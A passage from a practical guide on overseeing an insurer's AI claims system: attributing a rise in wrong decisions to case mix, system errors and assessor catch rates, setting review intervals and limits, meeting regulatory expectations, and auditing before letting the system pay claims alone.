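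The difference arises because a lower catch rate lets through more wrong decisions when there are more errors to catch. Missing an extra 20 in every 100 errors adds 200 wrong decisions if the system makes 1,000 errors, and 320 if it makes 1,600. Neither order is more correct than the other, because both quantities changed between the same two quarters.

One solution is to calculate every possible order and take the average.

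| Order in which the analyst changes the quantities | System | Catch rate | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, catch rate, wrongful overrides | +1.5 | +3.2 | −0.7 |
| System, wrongful overrides, catch rate | +1.5 | +3.2 | −0.7 |
| Catch rate, system, wrongful overrides | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| Catch rate, wrongful overrides, system | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| Wrongful overrides, system, catch rate | +1.5 | +3.2 | −0.7 |
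| Wrongful overrides, catch rate, system | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +2.1 | +2.6 | −0.7 |

This average is the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. The parts always add up to the total, here 4 points, and a quantity that didn't change gets zero.

The decimals suggest more precision than the audits can support. With the sample sizes above, the system's part could be about 1 to 3 points and the part from missed errors about 1 to 4, so the office can't tell which was larger. The range for wrongful overrides is −1.6 to +0.2, so their fall may not have helped.

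### Splitting the system's part by type of claim

The system's own error rate rose from 10% to 16%. Suppose the office had recently started insuring solar panels, and a season of hail then brought in many claims for them.

| | Share of claims, launch | Share of claims, later | System wrong, launch | System wrong, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel claims | 5% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| All other claims | 95% | 80% | 9% | 10% |

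The share of solar panel claims rose by 15 points. Averaged over the two quarters, the system was wrong on 34.5% of them and on 9.5% of other claims, a gap of 25 points. The change in case mix therefore added

0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points.

The rest comes from worse performance within each type. Again using average shares, that is

0.125 × 11 + 0.875 × 1 = 2.25 points.

Using averages gives the Shapley value for these two causes. The case mix would have accounted for 3.0 points if taken first and 4.5 if taken last. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that economists have long used a related calculation, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain differences in income between groups. For final errors, the same proportions divide the system's 2.1 points into about 1.3 from the case mix and 0.8 from worse performance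 within types.

The 29% is the least certain figure here. If 5% of the 700 claims in the launch audit concerned solar panels, the auditors saw 35 of them. Finding 10 errors among 35 is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 46%, so the apparent rise to 40% could be chance. The 3.75 points for case mix are more certain, with a range of about 2.4 to 5.1, because the log gives the shares exactly. The office can still narrow these ranges by auditing more of the launch quarter's solar panel claims, if it kept the files and the recommendations.

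### Harder claims can look like careless staff

So far, the analysis attributes 2.6 points to missed errors. Errors on solar panel claims may be harder to spot, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors had become careless. Suppose that in both quarters the assessors caught about 78% of the system's errors on other claims and 22% of those on solar panel claims.

| | System errors, launch | Caught | System errors, later | Caught |
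|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel claims | 145 | 32 | 800 | 175 |
| All other claims | 855 | 668 | 800 | 625 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 1,600 | 800 |

The overall catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, exactly as in the example, although the assessors did as well as before on each type of claim. Repeating the Shapley calculation with separate catch rates changes the conclusion completely. (It still uses one wrongful override rate for all claims.)

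| Cause | Points, with one catch rate for all claims | Points, with a catch rate for each type |
|---|---|---|
| More solar panel claims | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| System worse within types | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Assessors catching a smaller share of errors | +2.6 | 0 |
| Fewer wrongful overrides | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The office should therefore calculate catch rates by type before it draws conclusions about its staff. Even a fall within one type doesn't prove a lapse by staff, because errors can become subtler, for example when forged invoices improve. Seeded cases, which contain planted errors, can help distinguish these causes. If assessors catch the same share of equally difficult planted errors as they did at launch, the real errors have probably become harder to spot. If they catch a smaller share, something about the assessors or their working conditions has changed, but the cause could still be a doubled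 workload rather than a lapse.

### Matching causes to remedies

Each cause calls for a different first response.

| Cause | First remedy to consider |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | Correct the form, the scan or the data feed |
| More claims of a difficult type | Send that type to specialists |
| System worse within types | Involve the vendor, or return to the earlier version |
| Wrong recommendations missed | Change the screen, the workload or the training |
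| Right recommendations reversed | Show assessors how their overrides turned out |
| Process failure | Change the rule that caused it |

Wang draws similar distinctions for lenders. A new type of loan needs separate monitoring and perhaps its own approval threshold, while a lasting change in the mix needs a new benchmark. Wang would recalibrate or rebuild the model only if neither the mix nor other changes in the borrowers can explain a decline. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would make a data steward responsible for faulty inputs and a workflow owner responsible for unsafe reliance.

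The Shapley values do not predict how much a remedy will reduce the final error rate. In the original calculation, with one catch rate for all claims, the fall in the catch rate accounts for 2.6 points, but restoring it to 70% in the later quarter would cut the final error rate by 3.2 points, because the system now makes more errors for assessors to catch. Restoring the system's error rate to 10% would cut the final error rate by 2.7 points. Doing both would cut it by 4.7 points, less than the 5.9 points from adding the two separate cuts, because each remedy leaves fewer errors for the other to prevent. To choose between remedies, managers should recalculate the final error rate with each one in place.

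### Methods that search for causes

In the example, the analyst had to suspect solar panels before calculating their effect. Several research methods instead compare all of a system's inputs at once, and many of them use reweighting. An analyst trains a second model to tell launch claims from later ones. If both quarters supply equal numbers of claims, a launch claim to which this model gives an 80% probability of being a later one counts as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 claims. The weighted error rate then estimates what the system's error rate would have been at launch with the later quarter's claims. In the solar panel example, it would be 13%, leaving 3 of the 6 points unexplained.

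Wang adjusts for the mix of products first, then reweights all the inputs, and treats any remaining change in results as evidence against the model. In one simulation, a measure of how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the earlier data gave 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the fall. In another, the measure fell from 74.6% to 27.3% but the reweighted figure was 75.4%, so Wang correctly attributed the fall to the model. Wang tested the method only on artificial data, and it always adjusts for the product mix first instead of averaging over the possible orders.

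*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the two periods only on cases common in both, because reweighting can't cover kinds of case missing from the earlier period. It divides a decline into three parts: an increase in hard but familiar cases, a change in how cases relate to their right answers, and poor results on unfamiliar cases. Reweighting the training data may be enough for familiar cases, but unfamiliar ones usually require new data.

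One of their tests shows that a correct calculation can mislead. A model that predicted whether people had jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 of the 8.4 points it measured to a change in how people's characteristics relate to employment. But the researchers had created this change by leaving education out of the model's inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, if the office had filed solar panels under "roof", its analyst would have found that the system was getting worse at roof claims and probably called the vendor.

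Other methods try to identify which inputs account for a difference in accuracy. Feng and colleagues studied a model that predicted hospital readmissions with 70% accuracy for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Most of this gap came from differences in the inputs. Testing each input for a change was little help, since nearly all had changed. Their method singled out two groups of diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental illness and substance use in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

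Sometimes results get worse because the data are wrong. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for groups of cases in which performance has declined unacceptably. When they moved another readmission model to a different hospital, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of patients. Their analysis pointed to the number of emergency visits, which they found the two hospitals extracted differently. After they corrected this, differences in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

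The two teams, which share several members, also studied models that predict public health insurance coverage, using census data from Nebraska and Louisiana. Feng and colleagues identified income as the main reason the relation between inputs and coverage differed between the states, whereas Singh and colleagues identified demographic variables. Feng and colleagues' earlier method couldn't have identified age, sex or race because it treats them as background and doesn't rank them. The causes identified therefore depend partly on which ones the analyst includes in the comparison.

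*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It uses Shapley values to explain a change in a model's average output, such as a bank's approval rate, by changes in the size of particular groups, and it reports how much of the change remains unexplained. On breast cancer data, the predicted share of malignant cases fell by 25.3 percentage points, and a change in one feature of the cells explained nearly all of the drop. However, the researchers chose this explanation from 100 candidates because it was the most complete, and it may not be the true one. The office could use this method the day "reject" recommendations jump, but it wouldn't show whether the rejections were wrong.

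The best evidence for these methods is that some remedies based on them worked. In the insurance study, Singh and colleagues updated the model only for the affected group, and its overall AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining the model for everyone gave 0.730 and made it worse for some people, although the ranges for the two updated models' overall AUCs overlap. These methods explain only the model's performance, not that of the people who check its recommendations, so the office still has to calculate the catch rate and wrongful override rate itself.

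### A division is not proof of cause

The parts of a decomposition may share a cause, because the calculation divides up a change in results without identifying what caused it. Suppose a vendor's update makes the system misread more invoices and also removes the invoice from the assessors' screen. The system's error rate rises and the assessors' catch rate falls. The analysis attributes 2.1 points of the change to the higher error rate and 2.6 to the lower catch rate, although reversing the update might fix both.

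*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows that data alone can't always identify the cause. Suppose the office sees more fraud and more claims that involve a certain repair firm. There may be more fraudsters, who favour that firm, or the firm may have grown and be encouraging its customers to inflate their bills. The records could look the same either way. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the analyst to supply a diagram of what influences what, and they assume that the data include every variable in it.

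They tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on data from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to patients' ages. Training on additional data from older patients then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. But the researchers had made the age difference larger by removing older patients from the Midwestern data, and they call their work a proof of concept.

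The office can test some causes directly. To find out whether the update made the system worse, an analyst can run the audited launch claims through both versions. The claims and the right answers are the same for both, so any difference in accuracy comes from the software. To test the new screen layout, the office can give a random half of the assessors the old one for a few weeks and compare how many seeded errors each half catches.

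### What blame does to the data

Once an analysis attributes part of a change in results to particular people, they have a reason to influence the analysis. Assessors may dispute the auditors' decisions, and a vendor that pays penalties for errors has a reason to classify them as "wrong data". Everyone may agree to attribute the change to case mix, since no one is responsible for it.

The log can also become inaccurate if assessors avoid recording overrides. Suppose they start to face awkward questions about overrides, and correct 200 of the later quarter's 800 caught errors by editing the claim until the system recommends the right decision. Customers get the same decisions, but the log now contains 1,400 system errors, of which assessors caught 600. The catch rate appears to be 43% instead of 50%. The part of the rise attributed to the system shrinks from 2.1 to 1.5 points, and the part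 attributed to missed errors grows from 2.6 to 3.3. Trying to avoid blame has made the assessors look worse, and the office has more reason to train them and less reason to repair the system.

The people who sort the errors should therefore work for neither the claims team nor the vendor, and their report should give results by claim type and stage, without naming anyone. The office can still deal with an assessor who approves files without opening them, but it should do so separately, after reading that person's files.

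## Running the scheduled review

By now the insurance office has audits, an override log, incident reports and an analysis of why wrong decisions rose from 8% to 12%. The scheduled review is the meeting where someone with the authority to restrict the system reads all this and decides what to do.

### How long to wait between reviews

Each review takes staff time, but a longer wait gives a fault more time to do damage. Suppose a review costs the office £6,000 to prepare and hold, on top of the weekly audit, and about once a year a fault goes unnoticed until the next review. As in the two-quarter example, the fault causes 400 extra wrong decisions a quarter, or about 31 a week, and each one costs £100 to put right, for a total of about £3,100 a week. A fault can start at any time between two reviews, so on average it lasts half the interval.

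| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | £78,000 | £6,200 | £84,200 |
| 13 weeks | £24,000 | £20,150 | £44,150 |
| 26 weeks | £12,000 | £40,300 | £52,300 |
| 52 weeks | £6,000 | £80,600 | £86,600 |

If *R* is the cost of a review, *λ* the number of such faults a year and *c* the weekly cost of a fault, the cheapest interval in weeks is

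√(2 × 52 × *R* ÷ (*λc*)) = √(104 × 6,000 ÷ 3,100) ≈ 14.

Because of the square root, an office that misjudges the cost of an error by a factor of four will get an interval wrong only by a factor of two, so rough guesses are good enough. With four times as many claims and the same error rates, the best interval would be 7 weeks. If each wrong decision cost £1,000, it would be between 4 and 5 weeks, and quarterly reviews would be too infrequent.

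The formula assumes that every review finds the fault, but the chance of finding it depends on how much evidence has come in. At 31 audited acceptances a week, a four-week review would have 124, giving it a 58% chance of detecting the rise in the missed-error share from 3.4% to 9.1%. A quarterly review would have 400, giving it a 98% chance. An office that wants equally reliable reviews every four weeks has to audit about 100 accepted claims a week. Even a quarter is too short to detect a rise to 6% reliably, so the office should also pool the last two quarters. This raises the chance of detecting it from 45% to 79% if the higher rate lasted for both.

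A quarter provides hardly any evidence about rare kinds of claim. If the office gets 60 claims for thatched roofs each quarter, auditors could read every one and still have only 240 after a year. The office might review the system's results on those claims once a year and have assessors open every file in the meantime.

Slow outcomes limit what frequent reviews can achieve. Suppose a lender needs 12 months of repayments to judge a loan. If its decisions get worse the day after a review, quarterly reviews could take 15 months to show it and monthly reviews 13, so three times as many meetings would save two months. Watching for missed payments in the first 60 days would help more. In the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), US bank regulators recommended such "early warning" measures for models that forecast far ahead, but not as a replacement for checking the final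 outcomes. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

Slow drift is easy to miss at any review interval if reviewers compare each result only with the previous one. Suppose the missed-error share rises by half a percentage point every quarter, from 3.4% to 7.4% over two years. No single quarterly rise would stand out from chance, but an audit of 400 would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the full rise if reviewers compared its result with the reference period, the closely checked months after launch.

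### Events that bring a review forward

A court ruling can make hundreds of recommendations wrong overnight, and no reasonable review interval is short enough to catch that in time. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a commentary for insurers, recommends reviewing at a regular interval that suits the risk and keeping a list of events that automatically trigger closer scrutiny. The office's list might look like this.

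| Event | What to examine first |
|---|---|
| A new version of the system | Both versions' results on the same audited claims |
| A new kind of claim | Each of the first 100 claims |
| A serious incident | Past decisions that may have the same fault |
| A chart crossing its limit | An extra audit, then a review if the audit confirms the change |
| A new law or court ruling | Recommendations that rely on the old rule |
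| Complaints concentrated in one group of customers | Error rates for that group |

A new version should be reviewed before it handles real claims. The 2011 OCC guidance recommends testing the original and the adjusted model against the same known outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

This is possible only if someone tells the office that a new version is coming. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes a hypothetical triage tool built on another company's general-purpose model. When that company retrains its model, the tool starts to rank patients differently, although the organisation using it has changed nothing. The paper's sample file for handling this refers to a contract clause on upstream changes, and includes new tests against the earlier results and a way to return to the last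 validated version. Khan and Saeed have not tried their procedure, but the office could sensibly ask its vendor for the same contract clause.

An early review can be limited to the affected claims. The next full review should still take place on its scheduled date, since repeated early reviews could otherwise postpone it indefinitely.

### The papers and the people

Everyone should get the papers about a week ahead.

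| Paper | Contents |
|---|---|
| Results for each kind of claim | Error rate, catch rate, missed-error share and wrongful override rate, with their ranges, reference values and limits |
| Causes | The attribution analysis, with its uncertainties |
| Incidents and near misses | Separate faults, the number of claims each affected, and reporting rates |
| Changes since the last review | System versions, policy wording, screens, staffing and workload |
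| Audit record | How auditors chose the claims, how many they read and how often they disagreed |
| Earlier decisions | What managers decided last time, whether anyone did it and whether it worked |

The last paper is the easiest to leave out. If it is missing, managers can agree on new training for assessors at the March, June and September reviews without learning that the March course never took place.

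The chair of the review needs the authority to restrict the system. The chair should not be the system's owner, who is the manager who runs it and whose budget benefits from it. The owner explains the results at the review and carries out its decisions. The head of the audit team presents the error rates and should report to someone other than the owner. An assessor who uses the system every day should also attend, because they can often explain a strange figure in a minute. The vendor should join to answer questions and leave before the decision.

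Someone from the complaints team should attend too. The 2011 OCC guidance warns that the people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A claims manager with a budget to meet will probably notice wrong payments sooner than wrong rejections, because wrong rejections save money. The complaints team hears from the people whose claims were wrongly rejected.

Bank regulators call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". In 2011 they wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence, and that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in the result. They suggested judging influence by whether models had changed after validation. The office could apply that test to its own reviews. If eight in a row have changed nothing, either the system has been unusually stable or the reviewers have no real influence.

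The reviewers' names and powers should be written down. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with stated authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Limits set before the results arrive

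Before the quarter begins, managers should set a limit on the share of wrong decisions and agree on what will happen if the system exceeds it. If they wait until they have seen that 12% of decisions were wrong, those who championed the system may well conclude that 12% is fine.

Suppose the office had set a limit of 10% for the final error rate. The later quarter's estimate is 12%, but with 300 audited overrides and 400 audited acceptances, its 95% range is about 9% to 15%, so the true rate may be within the limit. If the rule covered only "above" and "below", people at the meeting would argue about which applied. The office therefore also needs a rule for a third result, when the range includes the limit.

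| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole range is below the limit | Keep the present arrangement |
| The range includes the limit | Audit another 400 accepted claims within three weeks, and have assessors open every file of the worst kind until then |
| The whole range is above the limit | Restrict the system on the kinds of claim responsible |

If the extra audit finds errors at the same rate, the combined range narrows to between 10.1% and 13.9%, and the restriction takes effect. The temporary check matters during the audit because the office makes more than 90 wrong decisions a week at this error rate.

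The limit should reflect what the organisation can tolerate. If the organisation sets it slightly above the previous year's result each year, it will accept a slow decline. The organisation also needs separate limits for harms that an average would hide, such as the share of "reject" recommendations that are wrong.

### Six possible decisions

At the meeting, reviewers decide about each kind of claim separately, so they can expand the system's role in windscreen claims and suspend it for solar panel claims in the same review.

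| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Keep | Results are within the limits and nothing important has changed |
| Narrow | The system is too unreliable on some claims for its present role |
| Widen | Strong evidence shows that staff add little by checking |
| Retrain | The system makes errors that better data could correct |
| Suspend | A fault may be causing serious harm, or nobody knows how far it extends |
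| Retire | The system costs more in errors and checking than it saves, and repairs have failed |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists further options between keeping a model and replacing it. These include recalibration, which corrects the model's estimates without rebuilding it, and overlays, which are adjustments that people make to its output. If the office's system recommends paying about 10% too little on roofs, adding 10% to its figures may be a decent remedy until the vendor has a better one.

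In the attribution analysis by claim type for the later quarter, most of the rise came from solar panel claims and none from careless assessors. Reviewers might therefore narrow the system's role in solar panel claims and send those claims to specialists. They could ask the vendor to retrain the system on audited solar panel claims, and leave everything else unchanged.

An office can suspend the system only if it has enough people to do the work without it. Suppose a claim takes 15 minutes without a recommendation and 4 minutes with one. Suspending the system on 2,000 solar panel claims a quarter would add about 28 hours of work a week, close to one more full-time assessor. Suspending it on all 10,000 claims would add about 140 hours a week. An office that let the assessors who could do this work go after the launch can't realistically choose suspension, however bad the results are. Managers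 should check at each review that the office could still cope without the system.

The minutes should record the reasons for each decision, the person responsible, a deadline, and the result that would reverse it. For example, the specialists keep handling solar panel claims until an audit of 300 claims finds the system wrong on fewer than 15%.

### What bank, insurance and health regulators expect

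From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on models in banking was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2011-12. It told banks to review each model at least once a year, or more often if warranted, and to analyse overrides. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

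On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that text with SR 26-2, which contains neither expectation. The timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the data. The frequency of monitoring reports depends on the model's nature, its importance to the bank, and whether new data or methods have become available. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) confirms that the guidance no longer includes the analysis of overrides, and suggests that banks reconsider their fixed validation cycles.

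Accounts differ on what the old rule required each year. *The Model Has Changed*, by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong, lists annual reviews as required in 2011 but not now. However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes an earlier OCC statement that the agency's guidance never required community banks to validate models annually. The accounts differ partly because the first concerns reviews and the second concerns validations. Under the old rule, the yearly review could simply confirm earlier validation work, while the full validation was to happen "at some fixed interval".

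The old guidance was half right about overrides. A high override rate alone is poor evidence against a model, as the earlier examples showed. Overrides that consistently improve results are much better evidence, because a bank can establish the improvement only by finding out which decisions were right. If banks stop doing this analysis now that the guidance no longer mentions it, they will lose useful evidence about their models.

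SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a traditional statistical credit score but not a chatbot that recommends loan decisions. Banks are supposed to use their ordinary risk management to decide on controls for excluded systems. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

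For American insurers, the closest equivalent is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, the bulletin ties the strength of an insurer's controls to the possible harm to consumers. Regulators may ask to see an insurer's thresholds, audits and checks for drift. In March 2026, twelve states were piloting a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems.

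The US Food and Drug Administration concentrates on changes to a medical device. In December 2024 it formalised predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer first applying for authorisation describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. Khan and Saeed cite a study which found that few of the machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. The office could similarly agree with its vendor which updates need only a standard test and which need a full review.

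### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems divide the work between a system's provider and its deployer.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Appoint people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
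| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor the system as the instructions describe, and pass relevant information to the provider |

The deployer's column comes from the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which reproduces the law. Article 26 sets no interval for reviews. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk (roughly, to health, safety or fundamental rights), it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the basic monitoring duty by following those rules.

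The reviews described here need more than six months of logs. An office that deletes its records after six months can't compare this quarter with the reference period, and a lender that did the same would lose the recommendation before learning whether the borrower repaid. Privacy law may limit how long an organisation can keep personal data, so it should decide early which fields to keep and which to delete or anonymise.

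Article 72 covers monitoring by the provider, known as post-market monitoring. According to the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, the provider's data may come from deployers, so it could include a deployer's audit results.

The main high-risk rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, so some providers may have only three months to use them before the rules apply. Systems already in use lose their exemption if their design changes significantly, and providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must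 comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor's update could therefore bring an old system under the Act, which is another reason for each review to list the changes since the last one.

### Scheduled reviews or continuous monitoring

There is little direct evidence that scheduled reviews improve decisions. Bank regulators cited supervisory and industry experience as the basis for the yearly review in 2011, and gave much the same basis for dropping it in 2026. Nobody appears to have compared similar organisations that review their AI systems at different intervals. An insurer with twelve offices could test the effect of review frequency by randomly assigning six to quarterly reviews and six to yearly ones, then comparing their final error rates after two years.

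What a review examines probably matters at least as much as how often it happens. For the US veterans' health model described earlier, a review of overall accuracy would have missed the decline whether it was monthly or yearly.

The argument for continuous monitoring is that systems and claims can change between scheduled reviews. Insurance Thought Leadership notes that NIST lists how often to monitor, and whether the frequency should depend on risk, among the unresolved questions. The formula for the review interval partly answers this by showing that good continuous monitoring reduces how often reviews are needed. If weekly charts catch three out of every four faults early, the number left for the review to find falls from one a year to one every four years, and the best interval between reviews doubles from 14 weeks to about 28.

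Charts don't remove the need for scheduled reviews, because a chart can't determine whether customers should put up with a 12% error rate or whether the office should stop using the system. Charts also cover only the signals someone chose, and their limits can go out of date. The 2011 OCC guidance made checking whether the existing checks were sufficient a second task of the yearly review, and this still seems worthwhile. Once a year, the office could add 400 errors to a copy of an old quarter's data, run it through the charts, and see how many weeks pass before anything raises an alarm.

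## Changing what the system may decide and how far staff rely on it

A review affects claimants only if managers change what the system may decide or assessors change how they treat its recommendations. What the system may decide is set in the software, so a manager can restrict it in an afternoon and check the log the next day to confirm the change. An email asking twenty assessors to be more careful may not change how much they rely on the system, because that reliance is a habit.

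Changing what the system may decide and changing how far staff rely on it need separate plans. Suppose the system decides one kind of claim alone and gets 3% of those claims wrong, and managers hand the final decision back to assessors. If the assessors catch only one in ten of the system's errors, 2.7% of the decisions will still be wrong.

### Letting the system pay one kind of claim

The insurance office wants the system to pay some windscreen claims without an assessor. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 100 of 6,000 windscreen claims, or 1.7%, which may be too many. But suppose 3,000 of the 6,000 are for less than £300, include an invoice from an approved repairer and get a "pay" recommendation. The office could let the system pay those without an assessor and keep sending all other windscreen claims, including every proposed rejection, to assessors.

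The limit on the error rate should depend on how much the system saves and how much its errors cost. If an assessor spends four minutes on each of the 3,000 claims, letting the system decide saves 200 hours a quarter, worth £5,000 at £25 an hour. At an error rate of 1%, the system would wrongly pay 30 claims, which at an average of £150 costs £4,500. A limit of 1% is therefore close to the break-even point.

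To test the system against that limit, auditors draw 300 of these recommendations at random and decide the claims again blind. Managers grant the permission only if all 300 were right. By the rule of three, a system that passes has an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because a system that is wrong on exactly 1% of claims would pass only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A statistical note on a University of York site, *single event*, uses a stricter version that gives a system with a 1% error rate a 2.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. Under that version, the office would need 368 claims without an error.

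The auditors' sample has to include recommendations that assessors reversed, because nobody will reverse them once the system pays claims without an assessor. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 recommendations are wrong and assessors catch 14 of them. A random sample of 300 from all 3,000 has about a 12% chance of containing no errors. If the auditors instead draw the 300 only from accepted claims, that chance rises to about 53%, because those claims include only the six errors that assessors missed.

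One error is enough to fail the test.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 claims | Claims needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

The office should choose its test before the audit starts. If it audits 300 claims and adds another 173 if it finds one error, a system with a 1% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing, up from about 5% with the first 300 alone. A system that is wrong once in 200 claims is well within the limit, but has only a 22% chance of passing the 300-claim test, which allows no errors.

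The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make claims about reliability dangerously optimistic. Suppose ten repairers each sent 30 of the 300 invoices, and the system reads each repairer's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The audit has then tested only ten layouts, and up to 26% of all layouts could still cause errors. The office should draw its sample from many repairers and several weeks, and keep claims with an unfamiliar layout out of the class.

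Even a system that passes will make mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, a quarter with 3,000 payments has only a 5% chance of being error-free. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability of future operation without failure, which is the figure that matters if a single failure would be a disaster. For windscreen payments, managers can budget for a few errors.

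### How much old evidence still counts

An audit describes the system and the claims as they were at the time. How much of it the office can reuse depends on what has changed since.

| Change | What the office can keep |
|---|---|
| New version of the system | The right answers, but not the old results |
| Different mix of claims within the class | Results for the kinds of claim that still arrive |
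| New law or court ruling | Only cases that the ruling doesn't affect |
| No known change, but time has passed | Everything, at a gradually falling weight |

Rerunning the 300 audited claims after an update gives good evidence about the new version, provided the vendor didn't train it on those claims. The auditors should still check some recent claims, because the old ones don't show how the new version handles this month's invoices.

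The office may not know that the system has been updated. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that materially affect a deployed system's behaviour but are not publicly disclosed, including changes to its filters or routing that leave the underlying model unchanged. To detect such updates, the office could run the same fifty old claims through the system every Monday. If any recommendation changes, an analyst should ask the vendor why, and assessors should check the affected class of claims until the vendor explains the change.

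The office could discount evidence that is merely getting old by counting each audited claim as 0.8 of a claim after one quarter, 0.64 after two, and so on. The 300 clean claims would count as 240 after a quarter, and the limit on the error rate would rise to 1.25%. Auditors would have to add 60 clean claims a quarter to stay at 300, because 0.8 × 300 + 60 = 300. If they added 100 a quarter, the total would gradually rise towards 500. The 0.8 is a judgement about how fast the work changes, so the result would no longer be a strict 95% limit.

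Statisticians disagree about how cautious to be with such judgements. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information, even when no event has occurred yet. A deliberately pessimistic figure, it argues, can backfire when used in a later calculation. The office could sensibly use a candid estimate to plan staffing and a conservative one to decide whether the system may act alone.

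### Narrowing on less evidence than widening

Suppose the system now pays these claims on its own, and auditors check 100 of the payments each quarter. If managers wanted 95% confidence that the error rate was above the 1% limit before they narrowed the system's permission, they would need to see at least four errors in the 100. At a true error rate of 3%, the audit would find four or more errors only 35% of the time, but it would find at least one 95% of the time.

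Acting on one error will sometimes be a mistake, because even if the system is wrong on only 0.2% of claims, 18% of quarterly audits will contain an error. But resuming checks on all claims takes about 15 hours a week, or £385, while leaving a 3% error rate alone costs about £1,040 a week in wrong payments. Assessors should therefore resume checking after a single error, while an analyst looks for the cause.

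Factory inspectors have long used unequal rules of this kind. The US military standard summarised in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* lets them reduce inspection after ten batches in a row are accepted, but requires them to return to normal inspection after one is rejected. Inspectors who have tightened their checks can relax them after accepting five batches in a row. A related standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the cause of the defects to be corrected first.

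The office can copy both conditions. If the error came from a misread invoice layout, the system regains its permission once the vendor has fixed the fault and a new audit has found no errors. If the analyst finds no pattern, the earlier evidence still counts. One error in 500 audited claims leaves the limit at 0.95%, so managers could restore the permission without starting again.

### Why random audits have to replace overrides

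When the system pays a class of claims without an assessor, nobody can override it, so the override rate for that class falls to zero however many errors the system makes. Complaints won't reveal wrong payments, and seeded cases don't help because there is no assessor to test.

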